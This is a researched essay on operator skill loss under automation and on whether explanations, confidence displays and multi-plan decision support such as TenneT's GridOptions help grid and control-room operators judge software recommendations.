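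Both sides have a point, since neither set of studies tested experienced operators whose usual tool failed after working well for a long time. Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect in real work settings is unresolved. Professional crews may be less vulnerable because they train together and can correct one another, whereas many laboratory participants work alone.

A better test would involve teams of grid operators who had used a tool for a year. In a simulator, some teams would face a line failure with the tool working, some would lose the tool, and some would receive one bad recommendation. The researchers would record how long each team took to bring the grid back within its limits and compare these times with those of teams that had never used the tool. A failure would surprise each team only the first time, so the study would need many teams and would be expensive.

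### Doctors who went back to working without AI

Some of the most direct recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to point out suspicious growths. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be quite small or much larger.

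Unlike most automation experiments, this study observed experienced doctors doing real work. But nobody randomly assigned doctors to use or avoid the AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The patients examined without AI may have had fewer adenomas. The clinics also did many more examinations in total in the second period, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. A comparison group of similar clinics that never introduced AI would have helped separate these explanations.

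If the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have kept their skill but become used to waiting for the software to mark a growth, and so searched less actively when it was off. That habit might disappear after a week without the AI, while lost skill would take longer to rebuild. Testing the doctors again after several weeks without AI could distinguish the two, and a company would need to know the cause before deciding how to train people.

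Grid operators could develop the same habit with alarms and flagged overloads, but the comparison is otherwise weak. The doctors still handled the camera and examined every patient, sometimes without AI. An operator whose software balances the grid automatically may get no practice, which could make the loss worse. But she works in a team and can often run a simulation before acting, and her mistakes may show up on a screen within minutes. The 6-point drop is a reason to measure operators' skills before and after automation, but a company can't use it to estimate how much skill its own staff will lose.

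### How long could people run the system by hand?

A company may have to go without its software for much longer than a short handover, for example if a cyberattack forces it to disconnect systems until engineers are sure that they are safe. For its *2025 State of ICS/OT Security Survey*, the SANS Institute (2025), a cybersecurity training organisation, surveyed more than 330 people who protect industrial systems. It found that 22% of organisations had had an incident in the past year, and that 40% of the incidents disrupted operations. The organisations contained 60% of incidents within 48 hours, but took more than a month to fully remedy nearly 20% of them.

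If each respondent represents a different organisation, 22% is only about 75 organisations, and nearly 20% of those is about 15, so the exact share of slow recoveries is uncertain. A company may also restart its automation before it finishes all the repairs, so a month of remediation may not require a month of manual work. Even so, a company that can run manually for only two days would be taking a considerable risk.

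Running a service by hand for a month takes enough people as well as skill. Suppose one operator can supervise the service while the software runs it, but manual operation takes three people at all times. For 48 hours, the company needs 144 hours of work, or twelve 12-hour shifts, which tired staff could probably cover with overtime. For 30 days, it needs 2,160 hours, or 180 shifts. A company that has cut its staff to match the automated workload would not have enough people, even if they remembered the procedures well.

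Manual work may also be too slow for normal service. During Britain's 2023 failure, the staff who typed in flight plans would have had to work thirteen times faster to handle normal traffic. More practice might have made them somewhat faster, but not by that much. A company should therefore state how much service it can deliver by hand and for how long. A water company might be able to keep pressure up throughout a city for a week by sending people to the pumps, but a grid company can't replace protective relays with people even for a second.

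Only a drill can show convincingly whether staff could keep operating without the software. Managers who fill in a questionnaire may count people who have retired or procedures that depend on the failed software. An hour-long drill on a quiet afternoon would expose missing passwords and forgotten steps, but not whether there are enough people for a second night. Checking that requires a drill over several shifts, or at least a staffing plan that names the people on each shift.

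### Which remedies are worth paying for?

Bainbridge proposed that operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. This keeps their skills in use and shows them how the process is behaving that day. The practice works best where mistakes do little harm. Swiss grid balancing is a good candidate, because the secondary reserve makes up for wrong orders.

Swissgrid estimates that the Autopilot saves €20 million a year, or about €570 per quarter-hour. At that rate, an eight-hour shift without it would cost about €18,000, assuming that operators forgo the whole saving. If there were six teams and each worked one shift a month by hand, the 72 shifts a year would cost about €1.3 million, less than 7% of the estimated annual saving. If Swissgrid chose the shifts at random, they would also provide the baseline that its savings estimate lacks.

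Managers will be tempted to schedule periods without the tool when the grid is quiet, which maintains ordinary skills but gives no practice with emergencies. Some systems can't run without their software even for a quiet hour. The Maeslant barrier's operators can practise during scheduled tests, but nobody would give them control during a real storm just for practice.

Operators can practise handling emergencies on simulators, which don't always have to be elaborate. Bainbridge argued that a very primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, and that simple pictures are enough to train people to recognise some faults. Operators need a realistic simulator to practise fast reactions, and a dynamic one to practise on faults that develop over time. A trainer could also freeze a data feed without warning and time how long operators take to notice, which would have been a useful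 exercise for FirstEnergy's control room.

No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted operators to practise general strategies for working out what is wrong from the information they have. It makes little sense to train operators only to follow instructions, because companies keep them in the control room partly to handle what written procedures can't cover.

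Bainbridge also considered whether companies should keep operators alert by making the computer fail more often, and rejected the idea because operators would stop trusting the computer. A company could avoid some of this loss of trust by inserting false recommendations that the system blocks before they take effect, and telling operators that it does so. But operators would have to spend time on false recommendations during real shifts, so it seems better to start in a simulator.

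The evidence for these remedies is weaker than the evidence for the problem. Bainbridge drew on earlier studies of fault training, but she reported no trial of whether regular manual practice preserves skills over years of automation. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis first trained participants with automation failures, so they can't show how much such training would help. Manual practice is still worth adopting where it costs as little as it seems to in Switzerland. A company that pays for an expensive simulator should test its operators with and without the training, then test them again six months later to see how often the training should be repeated.

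Training also takes people away from the control room, so there must be enough staff to cover for them. If each operator needs four days a year in a simulator, a team of 30 loses 120 working days, or more than half of one person's working year. Managers may resist hiring extra staff so that operators can train for events that almost never happen, particularly if they bought the software to save staff. But the less often the software fails, the less practice operators get from real failures. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

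Operators still need this practice even when they have a clearer display. Bainbridge cited memory research suggesting that people remember information better if they have had to think about its meaning. She wondered whether an operator who takes in everything at a glance would learn less about how the process works. This was speculation, and a clear display does help when there are only five minutes to decide. But an operator who understands every recommendation as it appears could still be unable to come up with her own when the screen goes blank.

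## Do explanations help operators make better decisions?

An explanation improves operators' decisions only if it leads them to carry out more of a program's good recommendations or reject more of its bad ones. Suppose a program recommends opening a breaker, and the company adds a panel that explains why. The operators may like the panel because it is clear and easy to use. They may trust the program more and so be more willing to act on its advice. They may also understand it better and be able to predict what it would recommend if the wind dropped. All of this can happen without their decisions getting better.

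Researchers can easily measure liking and trust with a questionnaire, but to measure decisions they need a realistic task that includes cases in which the software is wrong. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, surveyed 100 user studies of explanations. They cite an earlier review in which the questionnaires mainly covered transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust, and a program could score well on all of these even if its users approved a disastrous switching order.

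### Transparent automation in a nuclear control room

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested transparent automation on licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear plant. Their first two experiments tested the automation of individual components, such as interlocks, which block unsafe actions like starting a pump while its valve is shut. If a pump stops and the display shows nothing else, an operator can't easily tell whether a protective system stopped it or it broke down. In the third experiment, a program carried out whole procedures while the crew watched.

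van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describe the measures and results of all three experiments as part of a wider review.

| | Experiments 1 and 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| What the automation did | Controlled or protected individual components | Ran the plant through a cold start-up |
| What the transparent version added | Automatic activity next to each component, detailed displays for controllers and programs, spoken and visual messages | Two separate displays with the program's progress, alerts, list of actions and history |
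| Awareness of the situation | No change in experiment 1, better with some messages in experiment 2 | No change |
| Workload | Lower | No change |
| Response to faults | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Noticing deviations in the plant | Better | Worse |
| Completing the task | Better | No change |

The first two experiments are good evidence that transparency can improve decisions, because the crews responded faster and noticed more, which is stronger evidence than liking the displays. The gain in awareness is less certain because crews rated their own awareness on a questionnaire, which van de Merwe and colleagues suspect measures confidence more than awareness. The content of the messages may also have mattered. In the first experiment, the messages identified the failed equipment but not the cause, and awareness did not change. In the second, crews reported better awareness when the spoken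 messages also gave the cause.

In the third experiment, crews with the extra displays noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked less of its information. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews could not watch the plant and the program at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) cites a 2009 simulator experiment, possibly the same one, in which transparency overloaded operators and distracted them from their core tasks.

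However, the third experiment differed from the others in the kind of automation and in where the information appeared. Transparency may do little for software that runs a whole procedure, or it may work only in the displays that operators already use. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about the first possibility. Another experiment could test the second by showing the program's activity on the ordinary plant display. Until then, a grid company would be wise to mark an automatic action next to the breaker on the network diagram rather than buy another monitor for it.

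### What the reviews found

Van de Merwe and colleagues started with 1,575 papers and found only 17 that met their criteria for experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. More than half were military studies, in which most participants handled drones or assisted ground troops. Twelve of the 17 used students or other people without professional expertise. Four used what the review counts as experts, but two of those tested ordinary car drivers, and the other two tested the nuclear crews and a group of airline pilots.

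The results depended on what people had to do:

- **Responding to proposals.** Six studies asked people to accept or reject a program's proposals. Transparency never raised workload in these, and in three of them it helped people accept more of the right proposals and reject more of the wrong ones. Effects on speed went in both directions.
- **Supervising.** Five papers had people watch the automation and step in when necessary. Awareness and performance mostly improved, with the third nuclear experiment as the main exception.
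- **Only watching.** Six studies gave people no control over the automation. The results were unclear, partly because hardly any of these studies had a performance to measure.

Approving a topological action most resembles responding to proposals, so the review is mildly encouraging for decision support on the grid. It is less encouraging for software that acts alone. But the review counts only the direction of the results and does not estimate the size of the effects, because the studies reported their statistics too differently to combine.

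Airline pilots who checked an automated planner's suggestions for diverting aircraft did less checking when the planner was more transparent. The display may already have shown them what they needed, or they may have become complacent. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring how accurate their decisions were when the plan was bad.

Eight of the 17 studies based their displays on the same three-level military model. The lowest level shows the program's current goals and status, the next adds its reasoning, and the highest adds predicted outcomes and uncertainty. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed tests of this model and did not find the evidence for it compelling. Effects on awareness were weak, and designers had put the same information at different levels in different studies, so a result for "level two" in one study may not apply to another. They also wanted to see comparisons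 with a baseline version.

In a newer study, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 professional nautical navigators to interpret information from a system that steers ships away from collisions and groundings. According to the dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, transparency affected the navigators' awareness and task performance but not their mental workload. This fits the earlier results for people who evaluate a system's decisions, though interpreting a display in an experiment is easier than having to take over a ship.

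### When an explanation makes bad advice more convincing

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment with 131 students, who each made 200 choices between two unmanned vehicles for a mission. A program recommended one of the two and was right 75% of the time. For half of the choices, the students also saw which vehicle the program rated better on speed, fuel use and ease of detection, how it had calculated each score, and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account.

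With this information, the students decided faster, felt less burdened, trusted the program more and found it more usable. They also accepted more of the right advice, but did not reject more of the wrong advice. There were 131 people, and each received many wrong recommendations, so a large improvement would probably have been visible.

This matters because a common measure of performance can hide it. Researchers often calculate sensitivity, written d′, which measures how well people distinguish right advice from wrong:

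d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted).

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In an invented example, people accept 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, so d′ is 0.84 + 0.25, or 1.09. If an explanation raises acceptance of right advice to 88% and changes nothing else, d′ rises to 1.43. By this measure their judgement has improved, although they catch no more errors than before. In the experiment, too, both d′ and the bias towards agreeing with the program rose.

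The students could have caught more errors. When the program overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from its chart but still visible on the map, so they had to compare the two to notice the mistake. A student who looked only at the chart saw three bars and a consistent calculation. An explanation built from faulty data is usually consistent with the faulty recommendation, which makes both seem more credible. A grid operator would have the same problem if a program clearly explained why line A was safe, but relied on a reading that had stopped updating ten minutes earlier.

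Such explanations can still be worth having. In the earlier example of when human review pays, operators wrongly rejected 5% of good recommendations, and each review cost about €450 on average. If an explanation reduced wrong rejections to 3%, the average cost per review would fall to about €350, even if operators caught no more bad recommendations. Managers who bought the explanation to protect against errors may not have expected the savings to come from fewer wrong rejections.

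*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites studies suggesting that explanations help people reject bad advice only under some conditions. In an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues (2023), transparency helped people reject wrong advice when the program was less reliable, but not when it was more reliable. The participants may have stopped checking the information closely once they expected the program to be right. This is a concern for infrastructure, where companies install only software that is nearly always right. In a study by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), transparency made people accept more wrong advice and made them worse at telling it from right advice.

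Experiments outside control rooms have found similar effects. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output, but less able to notice when it made a large mistake. Rudin's case for interpretable models rests largely on developers who have weeks to look for faults in their data, so this finding does not refute it. But a company can't assume that operators will question a model just because its engineers can inspect it.

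Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) analyzed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Requiring an operator's approval may therefore reduce average performance if the software is better at the task, although an average over ordinary tasks is weak evidence of performance in a rare blackout.

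### Does it help to know how confident the software is?

Half of the 131 students also saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation, which the researchers had told them meant 90% and 60%. When the program was only somewhat confident, these students took longer and rejected more of its advice. But they rejected more of both the right and the wrong advice, so the information brought no overall gain.

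Confidence ratings are easy to misuse because low confidence is a reason to check a recommendation, not to reject it automatically. Suppose half of the recommendations are 90% reliable and half are 60% reliable. An operator who can't check any of them and accepts them all is right 75% of the time. If she rejects the less reliable half, she is right only 40% of the time on those, and 65% overall.

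Showing operators the software's confidence can help when low confidence means that the software is usually wrong. The paper describes a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots received advice about ice on their aircraft. Low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots were usually right to reject it. Pilots who saw the confidence level were less likely to follow wrong advice, but some rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was right.

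The researchers expected the students to study the explanation more carefully when confidence was low. Any extra care didn't improve their decisions, since low confidence had much the same effect with or without the detailed explanation. Instead of "somewhat confident", a grid tool could display something more informative that the operator can check, such as "the wind forecast for the north is two hours old".

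### A grid tool and one participant

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, has developed a method of testing power-grid tools with control-room staff. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) applies it to ACAT, an early prototype that uses a neural network to recommend what to do when the grid does not meet the N-1 rule. The reported insights come from one pilot participant, so they can reveal faults in the prototype but can't establish how operators in general would respond.

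He worked in a replica control room on a simulated grid with 118 connection points. Over three part-days, he dealt with seven scenarios both with ACAT and with only the written procedures, and never saw the same scenario twice in one day. The laboratory measured:

- how long he took
- how much he changed on the grid, such as generator output or switch positions
- how far the grid was still outside its limits when he had finished
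- the variation in time between his heartbeats, which falls as mental workload rises
- his own ratings of trust and workload, followed by an interview.

This is a much fuller test than Swissgrid's count of how often operators used the Autopilot. The participant rated his workload almost the same in both conditions, but his heartbeat suggested that ACAT made several scenarios harder. He took longer with ACAT in four of the seven scenarios. In five of the seven, he gave it average trust scores of 1.7 to 2.3 out of 5, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the written procedures.

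In one scenario, the participant took about twice as long with ACAT but changed the grid about half as much. Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that the tool objectively helped him even though he did not trust it. That conclusion is too strong, because he had already solved the same scenario without ACAT and may have found a neater solution the second time. In another scenario, he used ACAT first and still changed the grid less with it, which practice can't explain. But this was a single trial, and he was free to ignore the recommendations throughout.

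The most useful findings came from the interview. ACAT identified grid locations by number, but operators know substations by name, so the interviewee had to translate every recommendation before he could use it. ACAT also proposed disconnecting customers too often. Operators do this only as a last resort, and he solved all the scenarios without disconnecting anyone. He said that interpreting ACAT's advice took longer than carrying out a solution without it.

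Explaining the neural network in detail would not have fixed these problems. Of the statements about understanding ACAT, he agreed least with the one that said he understood how it would help him make decisions. He agreed more strongly that he knew how it behaved. Wenskovitch and colleagues therefore warn that more transparency may not be enough to build trust, and that the recommendations themselves have to improve.

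A company with enough operators could use the same method to decide whether to introduce a tool. The test should include some recommendations that the company knows are wrong. Otherwise the company would learn whether operators work faster with the tool, but not whether they would stop the tool from causing a blackout.

### How to measure calibrated trust

ACAT's low trust scores may be appropriate, since people should distrust a tool that recommends cutting off customers unnecessarily. A trust score means little without a measure of how dependable the tool is. An explanation that raises trust from 3 to 4 out of 5 is an improvement only if operators were relying on the tool too little before.

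Wenskovitch and colleagues, following Hoff and Bashir, distinguish three kinds of trust: a person's general tendency to trust automation, trust that depends on the current circumstances, and trust learned from experience with a particular system. Learned trust can change quickly. After the first scenario, the participant's opinion of ACAT's reliability and competence dropped, while his faith in its future performance rose slightly from a very low start. A company that asks operators about a tool on the day it arrives therefore mostly measures their general attitude to automation.

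Researchers can observe behaviour instead, but an overall acceptance rate doesn't show whether an operator's trust is calibrated. Suppose a program makes 950 recommendations a year in ordinary weather, of which 19 (2%) are wrong, and 50 in ice storms, of which 15 (30%) are wrong. Two operators each have time to check 50 recommendations. One picks them at random and finds fewer than two bad ones on average. The other checks every recommendation made during ice storms, including all 15 bad ones. Both accept 95% of recommendations unchecked and might give identical answers on a questionnaire, but only the second operator's trust varies with the program's reliability.

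To measure whether explanations help, a company needs to know how reliable its software is in different conditions, and then see whether operators check its recommendations more where it is less reliable. It should report the share of good recommendations that operators accept separately from the share of bad ones that they reject, because a single accuracy figure can improve even if operators get no better at rejecting bad recommendations. Bad recommendations may be so rare in normal service that only a simulator can provide enough of them to study.

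### Which information is worth showing?

All 17 experiments in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues compared less information with more. When a display added both reasons and predictions and results improved, it was often impossible to tell which addition had helped. The evidence for particular kinds of information is therefore weaker than the evidence for transparency as a whole.

The evidence is strongest for showing operators the current status, as long as it appears where they are already looking. The successful nuclear displays included it. In experiments with drones, people were more aware of the situation and reported less workload when they could see changes to a drone's past, present and planned flight path.

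The same experiments also support showing operators the limits of an automated system. A drone that had lost some of its abilities displayed messages such as "Please control my altitude and speed, I can follow my flight path", from which the operator can see which tasks she has to take over. A grid tool could show that it has checked line loads but not voltages.

Telling people the predicted consequences of an action is useful if they couldn't easily work them out themselves. In one experiment, a robot explained that it saw an obstacle on one side and was turning the other way. In another version, it added "in order to avoid a collision". People could already infer this, and the addition did not improve their awareness or performance. Their workload rose, apparently because they had more text to read. But a grid operator can't tell by looking at a breaker how much load opening it will put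 on a line 80 kilometres away.

Some automation does not need a display. Skraaning and colleagues give the example of electronic stability control, which corrects a car's skid without telling the driver how. But they also describe MCAS, software on Boeing's 737 MAX that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing expected it to work reliably in the background and left it out of the flight crew manual and the pilots' conversion training. In two fatal accidents, the sensor was wrong and the pilots fought a system whose actions they could not understand. Before hiding an automatic function, an infrastructure company should ask what operators would see if its input were wrong, and whether they would have to respond.

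### Time pressure, expertise and workload

The students had up to 25 seconds for each choice and nothing else to do. An operator may have five minutes, but she also has to answer the telephone and handle other alarms, so a short signal could be more useful to her than it was to the students. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* notes that graded alarms, which distinguish "potentially too high" from "too high", had helped people in earlier experiments that included a second task. Those participants had less time to check each warning, so they may have depended more on knowing which ones were serious.

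Which explanations help operators depends partly on their expertise. A newcomer may not mind whether a tool identifies a substation by number or by name, but ACAT's use of numbers slowed down its expert user. He also recognised that its advice conflicted with normal practice, which a student would probably have missed. However, *Novices as models of expert operators*, which reviews experiments with simplified nuclear control-room displays, found that students could stand in for professionals to identify workload problems if researchers adapted the tasks. Studies of whether operators would recognise a dangerous recommendation still need participants who know what a safe one looks like.

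One way to limit the burden is to vary the amount of information. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let participants choose how much they saw, but participants' decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed setting. People may not know what they need, and choosing takes effort.

Alternatively, software could choose what to explain and when. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, reviewed 100 studies on autonomous ships and found that unsafe human actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. They propose a system that estimates the operator's mental state in real time and adjusts its explanations accordingly. A busy operator might then have less to read. But the estimate could be wrong, and the system might hide the reading she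 is looking for because she seems overloaded. A simpler system would always show the current status and known limits in the same place, and let her open the longer explanation when she has time.

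## How can decision support be built so that operators can question it?

Operators can question a plan more easily if they have alternatives and enough time to compare them. TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid, designed its GridOptions tool to provide both. On the evening before each working day, the tool shows operators several plans for relieving congestion with topological actions. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version in enough detail to follow a plan from the calculation to the screen.

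TenneT began with a part of its 110-kilovolt grid that has little spare capacity, in an area where land is cheap and many companies want to build solar parks. Across the Netherlands, congestion has kept new customers off the grid, delayed maintenance and raised redispatch costs, so a remedy that needs only existing switches is attractive.

### Why nobody can try every plan

The tool can rearrange nine substations. Each has a switch, called a busbar coupler, that joins its busbars. Opening the coupler splits the substation into two parts whose circuits are no longer directly connected to each other. TenneT considers only arrangements with at most three open couplers and at least two lines on each busbar.

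That still leaves a great many. There are 9 ways to choose one substation, 36 ways to choose two and 84 ways to choose three. If there were 20 useful ways to divide each substation (an invented figure), the total would be

9 × 20 + 36 × 20² + 84 × 20³ = 686,580 arrangements.

The software has to test each arrangement for every hour of the next day and for every possible failure. With 24 hours and 50 possible failures, this takes more than 800 million power flow calculations. A plan can also switch between arrangements during the day, and just ten arrangements would allow 10²⁴ hourly sequences. An operator can test only a tiny share of them by hand.

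### How GridOptions narrows the choice

The tool starts with the fast, approximate DC calculation and saves more time by reusing results. For each arrangement, it works out what share of a line's flow would move to every other line if that first line failed. If line A carries 60 megawatts and 40% of that would move to line B, losing A adds 24 megawatts to B. These shares do not change from hour to hour, so the tool can update the flows without solving the whole grid again. It discards any arrangement in which a single failure would cut off part of the grid.

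The tool then picks the arrangement that stays within limits for the longest time. Next, it finds the hour that its choices so far cover least well and picks the longest-lasting arrangement for that hour. It repeats this second step until every hour has enough options.

To turn arrangements into plans for the day, the software treats each arrangement in each hour as a point on a map. Moving from one hour's arrangement to the next has a cost, and a shortest-path algorithm, like those in route planners, finds the cheapest way through the day. The cost combines five aims:

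- low loads while all equipment works
- low loads after any single failure
- few times of day at which anyone has to switch
- few open couplers
- small changes at each switch.

The best plan depends on how much weight each aim gets. In an invented three-hour example, the highest load on any line in each successive hour is 70%, 95% and 75% of its limit in the normal arrangement, and 78%, 75% and 77% in an alternative. A plan's score is the sum of its three hourly figures plus a penalty for each switch between arrangements, and the plan with the lowest score is best.

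| Plan | Sum of loads | Total if a switch costs 1 | Total if a switch costs 5 | Total if a switch costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the normal arrangement | 240 | 240 | 240 | **240** |
| Switch for the second hour, then switch back | 220 | **222** | 230 | 260 |
| Switch before the second hour and stay | 222 | 223 | **227** | 242 |

None of these plans overloads a line, and each is the cheapest at one of the three prices. If a program showed only one plan, its developers would have chosen the price of switching for the operator. GridOptions instead draws many sets of weights at random and calculates the best few plans for each. It also adds plans that keep one arrangement all day.

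The software produces far more plans than anyone could read, and many are nearly identical, so it groups them by the substations they use. From each group it selects the best plan for each aim, the best on average, and a few that require switching at the fewest points in time. About 20 to 30 plans remain for a typical day. Grouping is useful because the operator may know something the software does not. For example, if a maintenance crew is working at one substation, she still has plans that do not use it.

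Only these plans go through the slower AC calculation, in the same commercial simulator that TenneT uses for its other operational work. Operators therefore see more accurate loads, and a plan that looked safe only because of the DC approximation will show up as overloaded. They can't see the reverse error, because a good plan that the DC calculation wrongly rejected never reaches the simulator. The first version's aims also did not include voltage.

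### What the operator sees

The screen first shows the default plan, which keeps all busbar couplers closed. Operators prefer this plan whenever it is feasible. For each time step, a table gives the highest load with everything in service, the highest load after a failure, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark values above warning thresholds. In one example from the tool, the default plan would break the N-1 rule for many hours of the day, and an alternative that switches two substations in the morning removes all but one of the overloads.

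The operator can then open the results for each possible failure in a given hour, along with substation drawings in the same style as her main control system. Operators also asked the developers to mark equipment that nobody can switch remotely. Unlike the user of ACAT, she can check a plan in terms of lines and breakers she knows. Britain's NESO found that existing topology tools had minimal interfaces, which made them less effective in control rooms.

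At first, TenneT gave its control room a tool with a fixed shortlist of plans rather than the full search. The full search took too long, and a new set of unfamiliar plans every evening would have overwhelmed operators, who have to understand a plan thoroughly before they use it. Engineers created the shortlist by running the search on many past days and discussing the results with operators, and they could update it about once a month. Each evening the software only recalculates how the familiar plans would perform under the new forecast.

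The shortlist trades some efficiency for transparency. Operators have weeks to learn a plan, but on an unusual day the best plan may not be on the list. Faster computation would only partly solve this problem. IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026) describes a new in-house platform that made TenneT's standard security calculations at least ten times faster. A similar speedup in GridOptions could make it practical to run a new search every evening, but it would not help an operator understand 30 new plans before her shift ends.

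According to Viebahn and colleagues, simple plans can often cut the load on congested lines by 10–20%. A 10% cut would bring a line from 110% of its limit down to 99%, which could make redispatch unnecessary on some days. The researchers also found a significant improvement over the plans that operators often consider, but left the detailed comparison for a separate article. These reductions were calculated for proposed plans. Evaluating the plans in operation would require data on how often operators carried them out, how much redispatch they replaced and whether the measured loads matched the calculated ones.

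### Evidence instead of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a general version of this approach, which he called evaluative AI. Most explainable systems recommend an answer and then give reasons for it. An evaluative system helps users rule out unlikely options and think of new ones. Users choose which option to examine, and the software shows them the evidence for and against it. They can also compare it with another option.

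GridOptions only partly fits this description. Its table shows the weaknesses of each plan as well as its strengths, so the red hours count as evidence against a plan. But in the first version, once the operator has chosen the day's data, all the other controls only select a view of results the software has already calculated. She must test her own ideas in another system. The developers list interactive calculations as a possible extension, which would bring the tool closer to Miller's proposal.

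Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested evaluative AI using a measure called weight of evidence. It compares how likely a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true with how likely it is if the hypothesis is false:

weight = log (probability of the evidence if true / probability if false).

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. For example, using invented percentages, suppose an operator suspects that a meter showing low voltage is faulty. Neighbouring meters look normal, which happens in 90% of cases when a meter is faulty and in 10% when the voltage really is low. The ratio is 9, and its base-10 logarithm gives a weight of +0.95. But staff at a power plant have just phoned to report low voltage, which happens in 5% of cases when the meter is faulty and 50% when it is not. The ratio is 0.1 and the weight is −1. If the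 two clues are independent, they almost cancel out. A program that reported only the more likely explanation would hide how close the decision was.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that people who received evidence made more accurate decisions than those who received a recommendation or only an explanation, and took no longer to make them. They also relied less on the AI, although they slightly more often failed to rely on it when they should have. These results are more encouraging than those of many experiments with ordinary explanations, which often made people more likely to accept bad advice.

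*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, warns that evaluative AI takes more mental effort to use and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. An operator planning the next day has time for that effort, but one with five minutes left to relieve an overheating line may not. A company could offer operators several plans for the next day and a single prepared plan in an emergency, provided they had examined the emergency plan beforehand.

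Researchers are also looking for ways to let users challenge individual pieces of evidence. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes representing the evidence with computational argumentation, formal methods for working out which claims survive when some support or contradict others. For example, the argument that opening a coupler would relieve line A might face the objection that line C would overload. The operator could reply that line C can carry more in today's cold weather, and the software would reassess the plan. The position paper sets out a research programme and gives no evidence yet that such a system would help in a control room.

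### What eight operators could show

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who used it. They call it one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a transmission control room, while Leyli-abadi and colleagues call it the first. Each operator answered a questionnaire about trust and worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Three later carried out a few larger tasks freely while the researchers recorded what they did.

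| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the small tasks | 90 | 8 |
| Trust in AI decision support | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |

No operator failed a task. Four completed every task without help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. All three operators in the larger tasks worked in the order the designers expected. They looked at the default plan, found the congested hours and overloaded equipment, compared alternatives, and then examined the chosen plan in the same detail. They sometimes skipped the substation drawing because they already knew which switches to operate, which suggests that the fixed shortlist helps people learn the plans.

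The usability and workload scores are less informative than they look. The researchers chose two of the three operators because they had done especially well in the small tasks. This was meant to keep unfamiliarity with the tool from affecting the results, but it also excluded most of the people who might have struggled. All three operators gave a workload score of zero, which suggests that the tasks were too easy for the scale to measure any strain, and a later version of the tool could not improve on that score.

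On usability, the operators gave their lowest rating to how well the tool was integrated, at 3 to 4 out of 5. They were not very familiar with AI tools and disagreed about how much transparency they needed. Overall they were neutral about relying on AI but positive about its potential.

Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the test never included a poor plan. It therefore shows that operators can use GridOptions, but not whether they would catch its mistakes. Offering several plans does not protect against a mistake that affects all of them, such as a wrong solar forecast. A follow-up test could give operators an outdated forecast, or a plan that depends on a switch already out of service, and record how many notice.

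For his master's thesis, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) watched eight TenneT operators at work and found that forecast errors were a common problem. In one case, the load on part of the grid reached 110% of its limit, although the forecast showed no congestion there. The operator prepared a backup plan and waited. At 120%, alarms went off, and he used his main control system to test two ways to reroute the power. Neither relieved the overload enough.

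Operators often had to work backwards through several systems to find out why a forecast was wrong. Forecasts ran only every one to three hours and did not include the cause of a predicted problem. Each operator had six screens and shared a display wall, and GridOptions was one more tool to check against the others. Operators also compared its suggestions with their own judgement, partly because they are responsible if a plan goes wrong. Koster found that tools that condense data save time but also distance operators from the details they need for checking.

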